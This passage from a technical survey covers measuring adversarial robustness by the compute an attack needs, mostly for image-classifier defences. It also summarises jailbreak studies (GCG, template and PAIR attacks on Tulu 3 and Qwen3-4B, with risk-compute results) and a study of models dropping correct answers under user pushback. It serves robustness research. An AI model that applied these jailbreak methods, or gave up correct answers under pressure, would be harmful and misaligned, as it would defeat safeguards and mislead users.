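Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. Li, Krishnan and Padman use it in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) to study how long language models keep to a correct answer when a user argues against it. For each conversation, they record a time T and an indicator δ. If the model abandons the correct answer, T is the turn at which it does so and δ is 1. If it keeps the answer for all eight turns, δ is 0. An evaluator can record the same two values for every attacked image, measuring T in attack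 steps or GPU-seconds instead of turns.

Two functions then describe the records. The hazard h(t) is the chance that an image falls at step t, given that it has survived until then. The survival function S(t) is the share of images still unbroken after step t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)).

The evaluator estimates h(t) by dividing the number of images on which the attack succeeds at step t by the number still under attack at that step. The resulting estimate of S is called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. An image whose attack is interrupted counts as under attack until the interruption and is left out of the counts after that.

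Suppose that the attack on Defence A has succeeded on 300 of 1,000 images by the halfway point, when a crash ends 210 of the remaining 700 attempts. Of the 490 that continue, 70 succeed. The estimated survival rate is 0.7 × (1 − 70/490), or 60%. Counting the crashed attempts as survivors would give 63%, and leaving them out would give 53%.

The estimator works only if the reason for stopping an attack is unrelated to how hard the image is to attack. *Right-censored models on massive data* (2025) states the usual condition that the censoring time must be independent of the failure time, given the known variables. Using the same time limit for every image meets this condition, and so does a random crash. An evaluator who gives up on images whose loss has stopped rising violates it. Those images are probably the hardest, but the estimator assumes that attacks on them would have succeeded at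 the same rate as on the rest, so the defence looks weaker than it is.

The survival function also gives the cost per success for any time limit t up to the one used. The average time spent on an image is the area under S from 0 to t, and the share of images broken is 1 − S(t), so

E(t) = (∫₀ᵗ S(u) du) / (1 − S(t)).

An attacker can look for the t that minimises this. If an evaluator publishes S, readers can therefore work out how many GPU-hours an attacker who gives up sooner would need.

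### Accelerated failure time models

An evaluator who wants to know what makes attacks take longer can fit a model to S. In an accelerated failure time model, each variable stretches or shrinks the time scale:

S(t) = S₀(t / φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ).

Here S₀ is a baseline curve, the x's are properties of the defence or the attack, and the θ's are fitted weights. If φ = 10, every image takes ten times as long to break, as happens when a purifier makes each gradient evaluation ten times slower and changes nothing else.

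The main alternative, the Cox model, multiplies the hazard instead of the time. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on held-out conversations. The two ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but the accelerated models had roughly half the prediction error, about 0.18 against 0.34. The conversations had at most eight turns, so the result is only a hint about which model would suit images.

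Meyers, Reza Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, fitted accelerated failure time models to attacks on image classifiers. They trained one type of network many times on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the training settings and the graphics card. In each trial they attacked 100 images with the single-step fast gradient method. The models ranked survival times well on unseen trials, with a concordance of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicted and observed failure probabilities differed by about 1% on average.

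From the fitted curve they calculate an expected survival time, the area under S up to the latest time observed, t*. They then divide the training time per image by it:

TRASH = training time per image / expected survival time.

The name stands for "training rate and survival heuristic". A value above 1 means attacking an image takes less time than training on one, and Meyers and colleagues would discard such a model. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), presents the ratio as a way to reject vulnerable designs early. The ratio is less useful for showing that a design is strong, because a classifier can get a low value just by being slow.

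In the study by Meyers and colleagues, the time a network took to make a prediction predicted survival time about as well as the size of the change to the image. Accuracy under attack fell to the level of guessing on all three datasets, so the survival times mostly describe how long it took to break classifiers that did break. The researchers also timed whole batches and assumed that every image in a batch took equally long, though they acknowledged that some are almost certainly easier to attack. A good fit to such data can't show whether attacks succeed on the easier images first.

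Their choice of curves has a further consequence. They use the Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic families, which all fall to zero eventually. Stretching the time scale only delays this, so the model assumes that every image can be broken. Defence A does not fit, because on the evidence so far 60% of its images never fall. Medical statisticians have a remedy for diseases that some patients never get again, the cure model:

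S(t) = π + (1 − π) · S₀(t / φ).

The attack never succeeds on a share π of the images, and φ stretches the time it needs for the rest. Time-to-N mixes these two properties, so it may not distinguish defence A, which has π = 0.6 and a small φ, from defence B, which has π = 0 and a large φ. The estimate of π comes from the flat end of the curve, so it will be too large if the attack stops too early.

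Expected survival time, like time-to-N, can reverse a ranking. If the attack never succeeds on A's 600 survivors, the area under A's curve is about 0.6 · t*. If it succeeds on each of B's images at the end of a 600-second attempt, the area under B's curve never exceeds 600 GPU-seconds. B therefore ranks higher until t* reaches about 1,000 GPU-seconds, after which A does.

### Curves of success against compute

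Publishing a curve avoids having to pick one N or t*. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries for 16 image classifiers. They consider a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps more resistant than one that does so after 10. They also found that the order of two defences could change with the number of steps, and advise against ranking defences at a single setting.

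One can summarise such a curve by the share of images broken with a fixed amount of compute, or by the compute needed to break a fixed share, as time-to-N does. Hansen and colleagues prefer the second measure because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning and "half the error" often does not. Their argument is weaker for defences, since "60% of images survive" is also clear. Fixing the compute also gives a result for Defence A at every budget, whereas fixing the share at 50% gives none.

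Ehghaghi and colleagues built their risk-compute curves for attacks on language models. The vertical axis is risk, the share of harmful requests for which the attack has succeeded within a given number of steps. The horizontal axis is the average compute used per request up to that point, measured in floating-point operations, a processor's basic arithmetic steps. This average includes all the compute used on failed requests, but only the compute up to the first success on the others. Dividing compute by risk at any point gives the average compute per success for an attacker who stops there. The steeper the curve is at that point, the less extra compute the next success takes.

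One of their summaries is compute to a set risk, the smallest average compute at which risk reaches a threshold τ:

C(τ) = min { average compute : risk ≥ τ }.

They set τ at 50%. The table gives their results, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), for Tulu 3, an open language model released at four stages of training. The GCG attack uses gradients to find a string to add to the request, and the template attack picks from eight ready-made ways to disguise the request.

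| Stage of training | GCG: compute to 50% risk | GCG: risk after 10 steps | Templates: compute to 50% risk | Templates: risk after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |

The compute figures are averages over all requests, half of which have not yet succeeded, so the compute per success is about twice as high, or roughly 1,000 TFLOPs for GCG after preference training. Ehghaghi and colleagues write infinity where the table has "not reached". The attack had only ten steps, so the value is censored, and "more than the largest amount tried" would be more accurate. Setting the threshold τ also sets N. On 1,000 images, a τ of 10% means N = 100 and a τ of 50% means N = 500, and changing from one to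 the other is enough to reverse the order of Defences A and B.

Their other summary starts from the area under the risk-compute curve, which is larger when an attack succeeds early as well as often. They divide this area by the largest average compute and call the result average efficiency. It can distinguish between attacks that the threshold can't. Neither GCG nor PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, reached 50% on the fine-tuned Tulu 3, but PAIR's reported efficiency was seven times higher. The area is in units of risk times compute, so dividing it by compute should give an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP. Anyone reusing the metric should check which of the two the released code calculates.

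Any single summary hides changes in which of two models is easier to attack as compute increases. At low compute, PAIR did better against a safety-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, than against the ordinary version, but at high compute it did worse. The ranking could also change for an image defence that resisted quick attacks but failed against longer ones.

*Adversarial Frontiers* builds its combinations from a pool of attacks, repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per additional pass. This produces sets of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each extending the one before. More passes can lower measured robustness but never raise it, so if a new defence does worse at 4,000 passes than an established one does at 12,000, the evaluator can reject it without running the other 8,000.

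Unlike in the invented example, the rankings of the 30 classifiers hardly changed between the three budgets. However, the budgets count passes, so they don't account for how slowly a defence runs, and none of the classifiers are purifiers. The paper also warns that its pool of gradient attacks does not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients.

### Plateaus and slopes

If a curve is still moving when the budget runs out, its last value is provisional. One classifier in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested under a bound on the sum of all changes to the image, had a robust accuracy of 7.0% at 4,000 passes, 4.9% at 8,000 and 4.4% at 12,000. Stopping at 4,000 passes would have overstated the 12,000-pass figure by more than half.

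A plateau means that running the same attack for longer breaks few or no further images. Either the remaining images have no adversarial example within the bound, or the attack can't find the ones that exist. The curve looks the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and classifies 86.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, left accuracy at 79.7% with up to 20,000 queries per image. A white-box attack that averaged gradients over the noise reduced accuracy to 23.5%, so the NES curve was nearly flat because NES had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

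When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a small model and tried them on a larger one, risk rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. They attributed this ceiling to the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target. More compute on the small model would not have helped, so the compute used there is a poor measure of how hard the larger model is to attack directly.

A short plateau can also look like convergence when the attack is still improving. On one ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial Frontiers*, doubling the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 passes broke only one more image in 1,000. The next 4,000 passes broke five more, and AutoAttack, which averaged 3,244 passes, broke nine more than the 12,000-pass attack. The scale of the plot can also hide progress. The crude attack on Qiu and colleagues' defence needed more than 7,000 rounds to go from 70% to 90% success. That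 rise looks almost flat on a linear axis running to 10,000 rounds, but it is easy to see on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width.

An evaluator can use the failed attempts on a plateau to put an upper limit on the attack's success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Suppose the attacker tries once more on each of Defence A's 600 surviving images and every attempt fails. The success rate on those images is then below 0.5%. At 0.5 GPU-seconds per attempt, the next success will take more than 0.5 / 0.005 = 100 GPU-seconds on average. This lower limit is still less than the 600 GPU-seconds per image on Defence B. To raise it to 600, the attacker would need 3,600 failures in a row, six on each surviving image, which would take half a GPU-hour. The evaluator could then say that, for this attack, the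 next image on A takes more GPU time than any image on B.

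## Choosing which attack to time

A limit like this applies to one attack, and a different attack on the same classifier may need thousands of times less GPU time. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) timed four attacks on an undefended classifier, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and a single GPU. The fastest finished in under a minute and the slowest took 150 hours.

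### One classifier, four attack times

The four attacks search in different ways. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. The PGD attack takes only 40 steps but repeats them from 10,000 random starts. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses an optimiser, run here for 100,000 iterations, to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth attack, by Croce, Rauber and Hein, relies on the fact that many common networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. It finds the smallest successful change in one region, samples another region nearby and tries again, up to 400 times from each of three starting points.

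In the table, an image counts as broken if the attack changed its label within an ℓ2 bound of 0.4. This bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Before any attack, the classifier labelled 446 of the 500 images correctly.

| Attack | Time for 500 images | Images broken | Average time per broken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Under 1 minute | 342 | Under 0.2 seconds |
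| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 18 hours | 373 | 2.9 minutes |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55 hours | 400 | 8.3 minutes |
| Linear-region attack | 150 hours | 397 | 23 minutes |

At these averages, generating 100 adversarial images takes under 18 seconds with DeepFool and about 38 hours with the linear-region attack. Someone who timed only the slowest attack could truthfully report 38 GPU-hours for a classifier that has no defence.

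Part of the difference comes from the attacks' objectives. PGD searches for any successful change within a given bound, so an evaluator has to run it again for each new bound. The other three search for the smallest successful change, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every bound. Their times may include work done on an image long after they have found a change small enough for the bound in question.

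Most of PGD's 18 hours also achieved very little. With one random start instead of 10,000, PGD broke 355 images, which would have taken about six and a half seconds if every start took equally long. The other 9,999 starts broke 18 more images, at an average of one hour per additional image.

The fastest attack on one classifier may fail on another, so an evaluator can't time only that attack. Croce, Rauber and Hein also attacked an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples made under an ℓ∞ bound. At an ℓ2 bound of 2, its robust accuracy was 91.8% under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini–Wagner, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts and 3.2% under the linear-region attack. DeepFool broke only 33 of 500 images, so it has no time-to-100 on that set.

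Attacks also need less compute as researchers improve them. One recent improvement is to APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and forms part of AutoAttack. The untargeted version succeeds with any wrong label. The targeted version pushes the image towards one particular wrong label, and evaluators repeat it for several labels, which makes it stronger but much slower. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, got nearly the same results as the targeted version from an untargeted attack that starts with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then switches to a loss based on the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Their best variant, A+, first takes a few steps that push the image away from a class the model gives a low probability.

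On one CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, Variant A+ took 275 seconds on an H100 card and left a robust accuracy of 67.44%. Targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. On a larger network the times were 1,372 and 9,897 seconds, and the accuracies differed by only 0.01 percentage points. The saving was smaller on four publicly ranked models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked with five restarts, where targeted APGD took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as Variant A+. For the first classifier, replacing targeted APGD with Variant A+ divides the GPU time per success by seven, although the classifier's robustness is unchanged.

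### The cost of one attempt

For attacks based on gradients, a simple formula gives the cost of an attempt. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimate it as

C = K × N_S × N_R × N_E,

where K is the cost of one backward pass through the attacked model, N_S the number of steps, N_R the number of random starts and N_E the number of random draws that EOT averages at each step. A slow defence raises K, and a random one requires a larger N_E. Because the factors multiply, a defence that is both slow and random can make a thorough attack extremely expensive.

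Bakiskan and colleagues' defence cuts the image into small patches, describes each patch by a few strong features chosen partly at random, and rebuilds an image for the classifier from those features. One backward pass through the defence takes 5.4 times as much compute as a pass through the ordinary classifier. They attacked it with 20 steps, one start and 40 draws, for a total of 800 backward passes, which is equivalent to 4,320 passes through the ordinary classifier. They compared it with classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which they attacked with 100 steps from each of 50 starts, or 5,000 passes. The attacks on the two kinds of defence therefore used about the same amount of compute.

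With equal budgets, the search on the new defence was much shorter. A search with the same 100 steps and 50 starts, and 40 draws at every step, would have used 1,080,000 units, 250 times as many as the actual attack. The actual attack took 3.5 hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, so the longer one would have taken about 36 days.

In this case the longer search would probably have added little. When Bakiskan and colleagues increased each factor separately, robust accuracy fell from 39.53% to 38.93% with 100 steps instead of 20, to 39.25% with 100 draws instead of 40, and to 39.38% with ten starts instead of one, which took ten times the computation.

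The choice of model for computing gradients mattered far more. When Bakiskan and colleagues computed gradients through the defence, with a smooth stand-in for the one step that has no useful derivative, robust accuracy was 61.28%. They also built a second version with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reproduce the original picture. Adversarial images made against this version reduced the real defence's accuracy to 39.53%. The second version returns roughly the picture it receives, so the attack could treat the encoder and decoder together as the identity when computing gradients, as BPDA does with a purifier.

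The formula uses the same number of steps, starts and draws for both attacks and leaves out their success rates. In E = c/p, where E is the GPU time per success, C therefore estimates only c, the GPU time per attempt. Accuracy without an attack was 80.06%, so the direct attack broke about 23% of the correctly classified images and the transfer attack about 51%. Even if both attacks take the same GPU time per attempt, the transfer attack needs less than half as much per success. It probably takes less per attempt too, because its backward pass skips the encoder and decoder.

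### How attackers avoid the multiplication

An attacker can reduce K by computing gradients on something that needs less compute than the full defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used several such shortcuts against nine defences that do extra computation on every input. Some purify the image and others adjust the classifier's internal values. All nine take between 2 and 518 times as long to make a prediction as the static model underneath.

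The table lists them from fastest to slowest. The bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. "Claimed" is the robust accuracy that the defence's designers published.

| Defence | Slowdown | Claimed | Measured | Static model alone | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Transfer from the static model |
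| ATLD+: one corrective step, guided by a second network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | Gradients through the full defence |
| Anti-adversary: raises the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | Predicted labels only |
| AID-Purifier: makes the input look less like an attack | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | BPDA |
| HD: raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Transfer from a shortened defence, BPDA, EOT |
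| Closed-loop control: corrects internal activations | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | BPDA |
| ADP: denoises with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Gradients through the full defence, EOT |
| Contrastive purification: restores structure found in natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | BPDA, EOT |
| Self-supervised purification: minimises a second training loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | BPDA |

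The measured accuracy is below the claim in all nine cases. Five of the defences started from a static model that was already robust. Four of these made the model weaker, and the fifth did not improve it. Slowdown is a poor guide to robustness. The slowest defence has the lowest measured accuracy, and the second slowest is a point below its own static model. Both make each attack step take hundreds of times as long, but they slow the defender's predictions just as much.

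Of the shortcuts, a transfer attack from the static model takes the least compute, because each step uses the static model's K and the defence runs only to check the result. This was enough for SODEF, although its designers had also tried a transfer attack and found that the defence helped. They had used AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking. The static model was fairly robust, so most of the images they transferred were unaltered. On 1,000 images, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy when they transferred AutoAttack's output, and 52.2% when they transferred the altered images with the highest loss, whether or not these had fooled the static model. The same default setting had made contrastive purification look stronger than it was.

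HD takes 20 gradient steps on each input before classifying it. Transferring attacks from the static model alone left its accuracy at 65.9%, almost exactly the published figure. Croce and colleagues ran only 5 of the 20 steps while making the adversarial images, which cut K to roughly a quarter, and tested the images on the complete defence. Accuracy fell to 61.1%. The attack used five runs of 50 steps with four random draws per step, or 1,000 gradient evaluations per image.

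BPDA still needs the real purifier in the forward pass, which for self-supervised purification involves 110 forward and backward passes through the network. The defence's designers reported 51% accuracy against images transferred from a single-step attack on the static model. Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on the defence itself. At each step they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the purifier's intermediate images, instead of using only the last one. This reduced accuracy to 3.7%, but each image took about 110,000 passes for the purification alone. BPDA therefore saved only part of the computation, and an honest time for this attack would be long.

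Attacking the closed-loop control defence with a better gradient took almost no extra compute. Its designers had argued that an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, was infeasible, and had made their adversarial images on the static model with 20 steps of PGD. Croce and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published accuracy of 50% and measured 34.5% with the same attack. They then took gradients through the defence's final forward pass, ignoring the optimisation that comes before it. With the same 20 steps, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a longer APGD attack lowered it to 5.6%.

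The anti-adversary defence could be attacked without gradients. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers, which hardly ever changes the label. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, reduced the accuracy of both the defence and its static model to 66.6% with up to 10,000 queries per image. Transferring adversarial images from the static model was a stronger attack, reducing the defence's accuracy to 63.7%. An attacker who does this only has to run the defence, which is eight times slower, to check the results.

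Approximating gradients was the wrong choice for ADP. Its designers used BPDA, although every operation in the purifier has a derivative. Croce and colleagues computed exact gradients and took only 10 steps, but used 200 random draws at each. Accuracy fell from the published 69.7% to 33.7%. A long run of the designers' attack would have measured how slowly BPDA works on this purifier, even though anyone with enough memory could have run a better attack.

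### Removing the part that masks gradients

A defence can take a lot of compute to attack even when it makes predictions quickly. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, needs one forward pass through an ordinary image network. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes one of the highest resulting scores for each class instead of the average.

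Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 8/255. AutoAttack left 61.8% correctly classified, and plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average when generating the adversarial images, and tested those images on the real defence. This substitution alone reduced accuracy to 32.6%, and adding EOT reduced it to 27.5%. Using up to 400 steps, up to 100 draws per step and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. Taking the better of this attack and a separate one based on APGD gave 10.9%.

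An attempt with 400 steps and 100 draws uses 40,000 gradient evaluations, 80 times as many as the plain PGD attack, so the strongest attack is a poor choice for someone who needs only a few images. If the first attack without CrossMax also ran 500 steps, it used roughly 900 evaluations per success, counting successes as the drop from the 88.9% accuracy without an attack. The final attack used about 50,000 per success. The first attack determines the time-to-50 on this set because it breaks more than half of the images with far fewer evaluations, but the final attack is needed to show how few images are safe.

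Zhang and colleagues varied the number of draws in their APGD attack and saw no consistent gain beyond 100. Averaging 100 draws had presumably removed most of the noise in the gradient, so more would have lengthened the attack time without making the attack stronger.

In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages, and the program wrongly measured the bound at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages a colour value could have moved by as much as k × 8/255, and the resulting changes were up to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. This kind of error lowers both the measured time-to-N and the robust accuracy. In the corrected work, the PGD attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.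 The check takes one or a few predictions per image, which is negligible beside 40,000 gradient evaluations.

### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers are slow and random, so K and N_E are both large. DiffPure, published in 2022, takes 100 denoising steps to purify a CIFAR-10 image. Its designers computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification to avoid storing every intermediate image. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% at a bound of 8/255.

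Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted the gradients from the adjoint method, which are exact in theory but depend in practice on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a shorter purification process, which they call a surrogate. It removes the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps, few enough for an ordinary backward pass to fit in memory. They then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the complete 100-step defence. Under PGD with EOT, the defence's robust accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

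They also tried surrogates with larger steps. In the table, cost per attempt assumes that K is proportional to the number of denoising steps. Cost per success measures successes as the drop in accuracy from the 90.1% that DiffPure has without an attack. Both costs are relative to those of the 20-step surrogate.

| Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy | Relative cost per attempt | Relative cost per success |
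|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 62.9% | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The weakest surrogate needs the fewest GPU-hours per success. It broke about 139 of the 512 test images and reached 100 successes in a third of the GPU-hours. Evaluators should therefore use one attack on this defence to get a low robust accuracy and another to get a short time-to-100.

These attacks still needed a lot of computation. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 200 steps, 20 draws and 30 network calls per purification takes almost ten days on an A100. That is 120,000 calls per image. If one experiment is a single run over 512 images, the attack takes about 28 GPU-minutes per image.

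The same study found two other common attacks to be weak against diffusion purifiers. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6% and BPDA left it at 81.5%, compared with 46.8% for PGD with EOT. For GDMP, another diffusion defence, the published figure under BPDA was 75.6%, but using a surrogate with 24 denoising steps instead of 144 reduced it to 24.1%. BPDA assumes that a purifier returns nearly the same image it received. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on unaltered images and finds that this assumption holds fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression. Diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

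Lee and Kim's measurement of ADP also shows that an attacker can divide gradient evaluations between steps and draws in different ways. They used 200 steps with 20 draws each and measured 33.5%. Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% using 10 steps with 200 draws each, which takes half as many gradient evaluations.

A surrogate can miss weaknesses that the full gradient would find. Lee and Kim proposed a defence that purifies each CIFAR-10 image eight times, with a total of 470 denoising steps, and attacked it with several surrogates. The most successful used seven denoising steps and left accuracy at 55.8%, while one with 20 steps left it at 56.8%. On ImageNet, with a bound of 4/255, their defence kept 42.2% accuracy. *Keep It Real* later attacked it with gradients through the entire purification, in the run that occupied two A100s for two days, and estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%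 after 100 steps. An attempt that needed less compute, replacing the purifier with a trained imitation when computing gradients, had left accuracy at 69% even with a bound of 8/255. The figures may not all refer to the same bound, but the imitation's gradients clearly helped the attack very little.

Gradient checkpointing has since made full gradients the usual choice for careful evaluations. *ADBM* (2024) used it to attack DiffPure three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images and measured 45.8% robust accuracy. More steps or more draws did not break any more images. *ADBM* describes the computational demands of reliable evaluation as "high yet worthwhile". Lee and Kim's 20-step surrogate gave a result only about one percentage point higher, so it was nearly as effective against this defence.

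*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* gives the most useful comparison for timing because it reports times for three attacks on DiffPure, run on the same hardware. All three use PGD with 20 draws per step and a bound of 8/255. The accuracies come from purifying each image 50 times after the attack, and the last column divides the time per image by the share of images the attack broke.

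| Gradients used | Minutes per image | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 23 | 93.3% | 91.7% | About 1,400 |
| Full gradients | 18 | 93.3% | 41.8% | 35 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 87.1% | 50.6% | 11 |

The slowest attack is by far the weakest, as with PixelDefend, where ten GPU-hours produced no adversarial examples. Timing the adjoint attack gives a time-to-100 of about 2,300 hours, whereas the surrogate needs about 18. The adjoint figure is very rough, because it depends on one or two broken images. Lee and Kim found the adjoint attack stronger, leaving 74.4% accuracy instead of 91.7%. Using their accuracy with the 23 minutes gives about 150 minutes per success, still more than four times as long as with full gradients. The surrogate's figures also need some caution, because its lower accuracy before the attack comes from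 using fewer denoising steps, and some of its successes may not work against the complete defence.

Randomness creates a further problem, because the same image can fool DiffPure on one run and fail on the next. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded by chance. DiffAttack, which Kang, Song and Li presented in 2023, splits the purification into segments to save memory and adds a loss based on intermediate images. DiffPure's published accuracy under this attack was 46.9%. When the MEFA researchers ran DiffAttack on their own CIFAR-10 sample and purified each finished image 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%. For a second diffusion defence, the published accuracy was 54.7% and the rechecked accuracy was 67.7%. An evaluator who reports time-to-N for a random defence therefore has to state whether a success means one wrong answer or a wrong answer on average over many runs.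 The stricter rule adds little time if the evaluator applies it only at the end. For another purifier in the same study, rechecking saved images took 27 seconds each, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

That other purifier uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, and improves the score in 1,500 small random steps. Ordinary backward passes ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps, so researchers had relied on BPDA, which approximates the gradient and left accuracy at 54.9% in the original evaluation. Checkpointing makes it possible to compute full gradients, which reduced accuracy to 6.1%, but roughly doubles the time per gradient.

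Some papers on new defences still report results from attacks with known weaknesses. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and that PGD with EOT works better, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results are comparable with those for adversarially trained classifiers. This is reasonable for a ranking table, but a time measured with AutoAttack would be a poor estimate of how long an attacker who can choose PGD with EOT would need.

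For DiffPure, a full-gradient attack gives the best estimate of robust accuracy, but a surrogate attack gives the shortest time per success, so an evaluator who needs both numbers can run both. The surrogate is the attack to time if N is below the number of images it can break, about 36% of those tested. For a larger N, an attacker would try the surrogate on every image, then run the full-gradient attack on the images it fails to break. At the times in the table, this takes about 13,100 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 18,000 for full gradients alone.

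## Comparing times measured on different hardware

The three attacks on DiffPure ran on the same hardware, so their times can be compared directly. Most published times can't be. Song and colleagues timed their attack on a TITAN Xp; Yeh, Yu and Lu used V100s; and Al-Najjar and Jelasity used an H100. Depending on how an attack uses the card, an H100 may do little more work in an hour than a TITAN Xp, or about 80 times as much.

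### What a card can do in an hour

Manufacturers advertise a peak arithmetic rate, in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS). NVIDIA (2017) announced the TITAN Xp with 3,840 cores running at 1.6 GHz. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the peak is

3,840 × 2 × 1.6 billion ≈ 12.3 trillion operations per second.

The exact clock speed is slightly lower, and PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Releases TITAN Xp with Fully Unlocked GP102* (2017) gives the peak as 12.15 TFLOPS. Real programs fall short of this peak because the cores spend part of their time waiting for data.

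The table compares the TITAN Xp with three data-centre cards. The V100 figures come from NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2018) and the H100 figures from NVIDIA's product page. The figures for Rubin, a newer design, come from the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices in one operation. NVIDIA's page lists H100 tensor rates twice as high as those in the table, but the higher rates apply only to networks in which half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

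| | TITAN Xp | V100 (SXM2) | H100 (SXM) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, TFLOPS | 12.15 | 15.7 | 67 | 130 |
| TF32 on tensor cores, TFLOPS | None | None | 495 | 2,000 |
| 16-bit on tensor cores, TFLOPS | None | 125 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Memory | 12 GB | 16 or 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 0.55 | 0.9 | 3.35 | 22 |

Numerical precision makes the largest difference. TF32 stores each number in 32 bits but multiplies with fewer significant digits. NVIDIA advertises that programs can use it "with zero code changes", so an evaluator who moves an attack to an H100 may change its arithmetic without noticing. Using 16-bit arithmetic raises the H100's peak to 15 times its ordinary 32-bit rate, but the TITAN Xp does native 16-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit rate, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces NVIDIA Titan Xp Video Card*.

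Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a card moves data between its memory and its cores. If a program does I arithmetic operations for every byte it moves, then

speed ≤ min(peak rate, I × bandwidth).

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the TITAN Xp, V100 and H100 all need about 20 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach their peak speeds. With TF32, the H100 needs nearly 150. Large convolutions, which account for most of the computation in an image network, can come close to that. Adding noise to an image takes less than one operation per byte, so tensor cores don't speed it up. A step with 10 operations per byte (I = 10) runs at no more than 5.5 TFLOPS on a TITAN Xp and 33.5 on an H100. The ratio of these limits is 6.1, the same as the ratio of the two cards' memory bandwidths.

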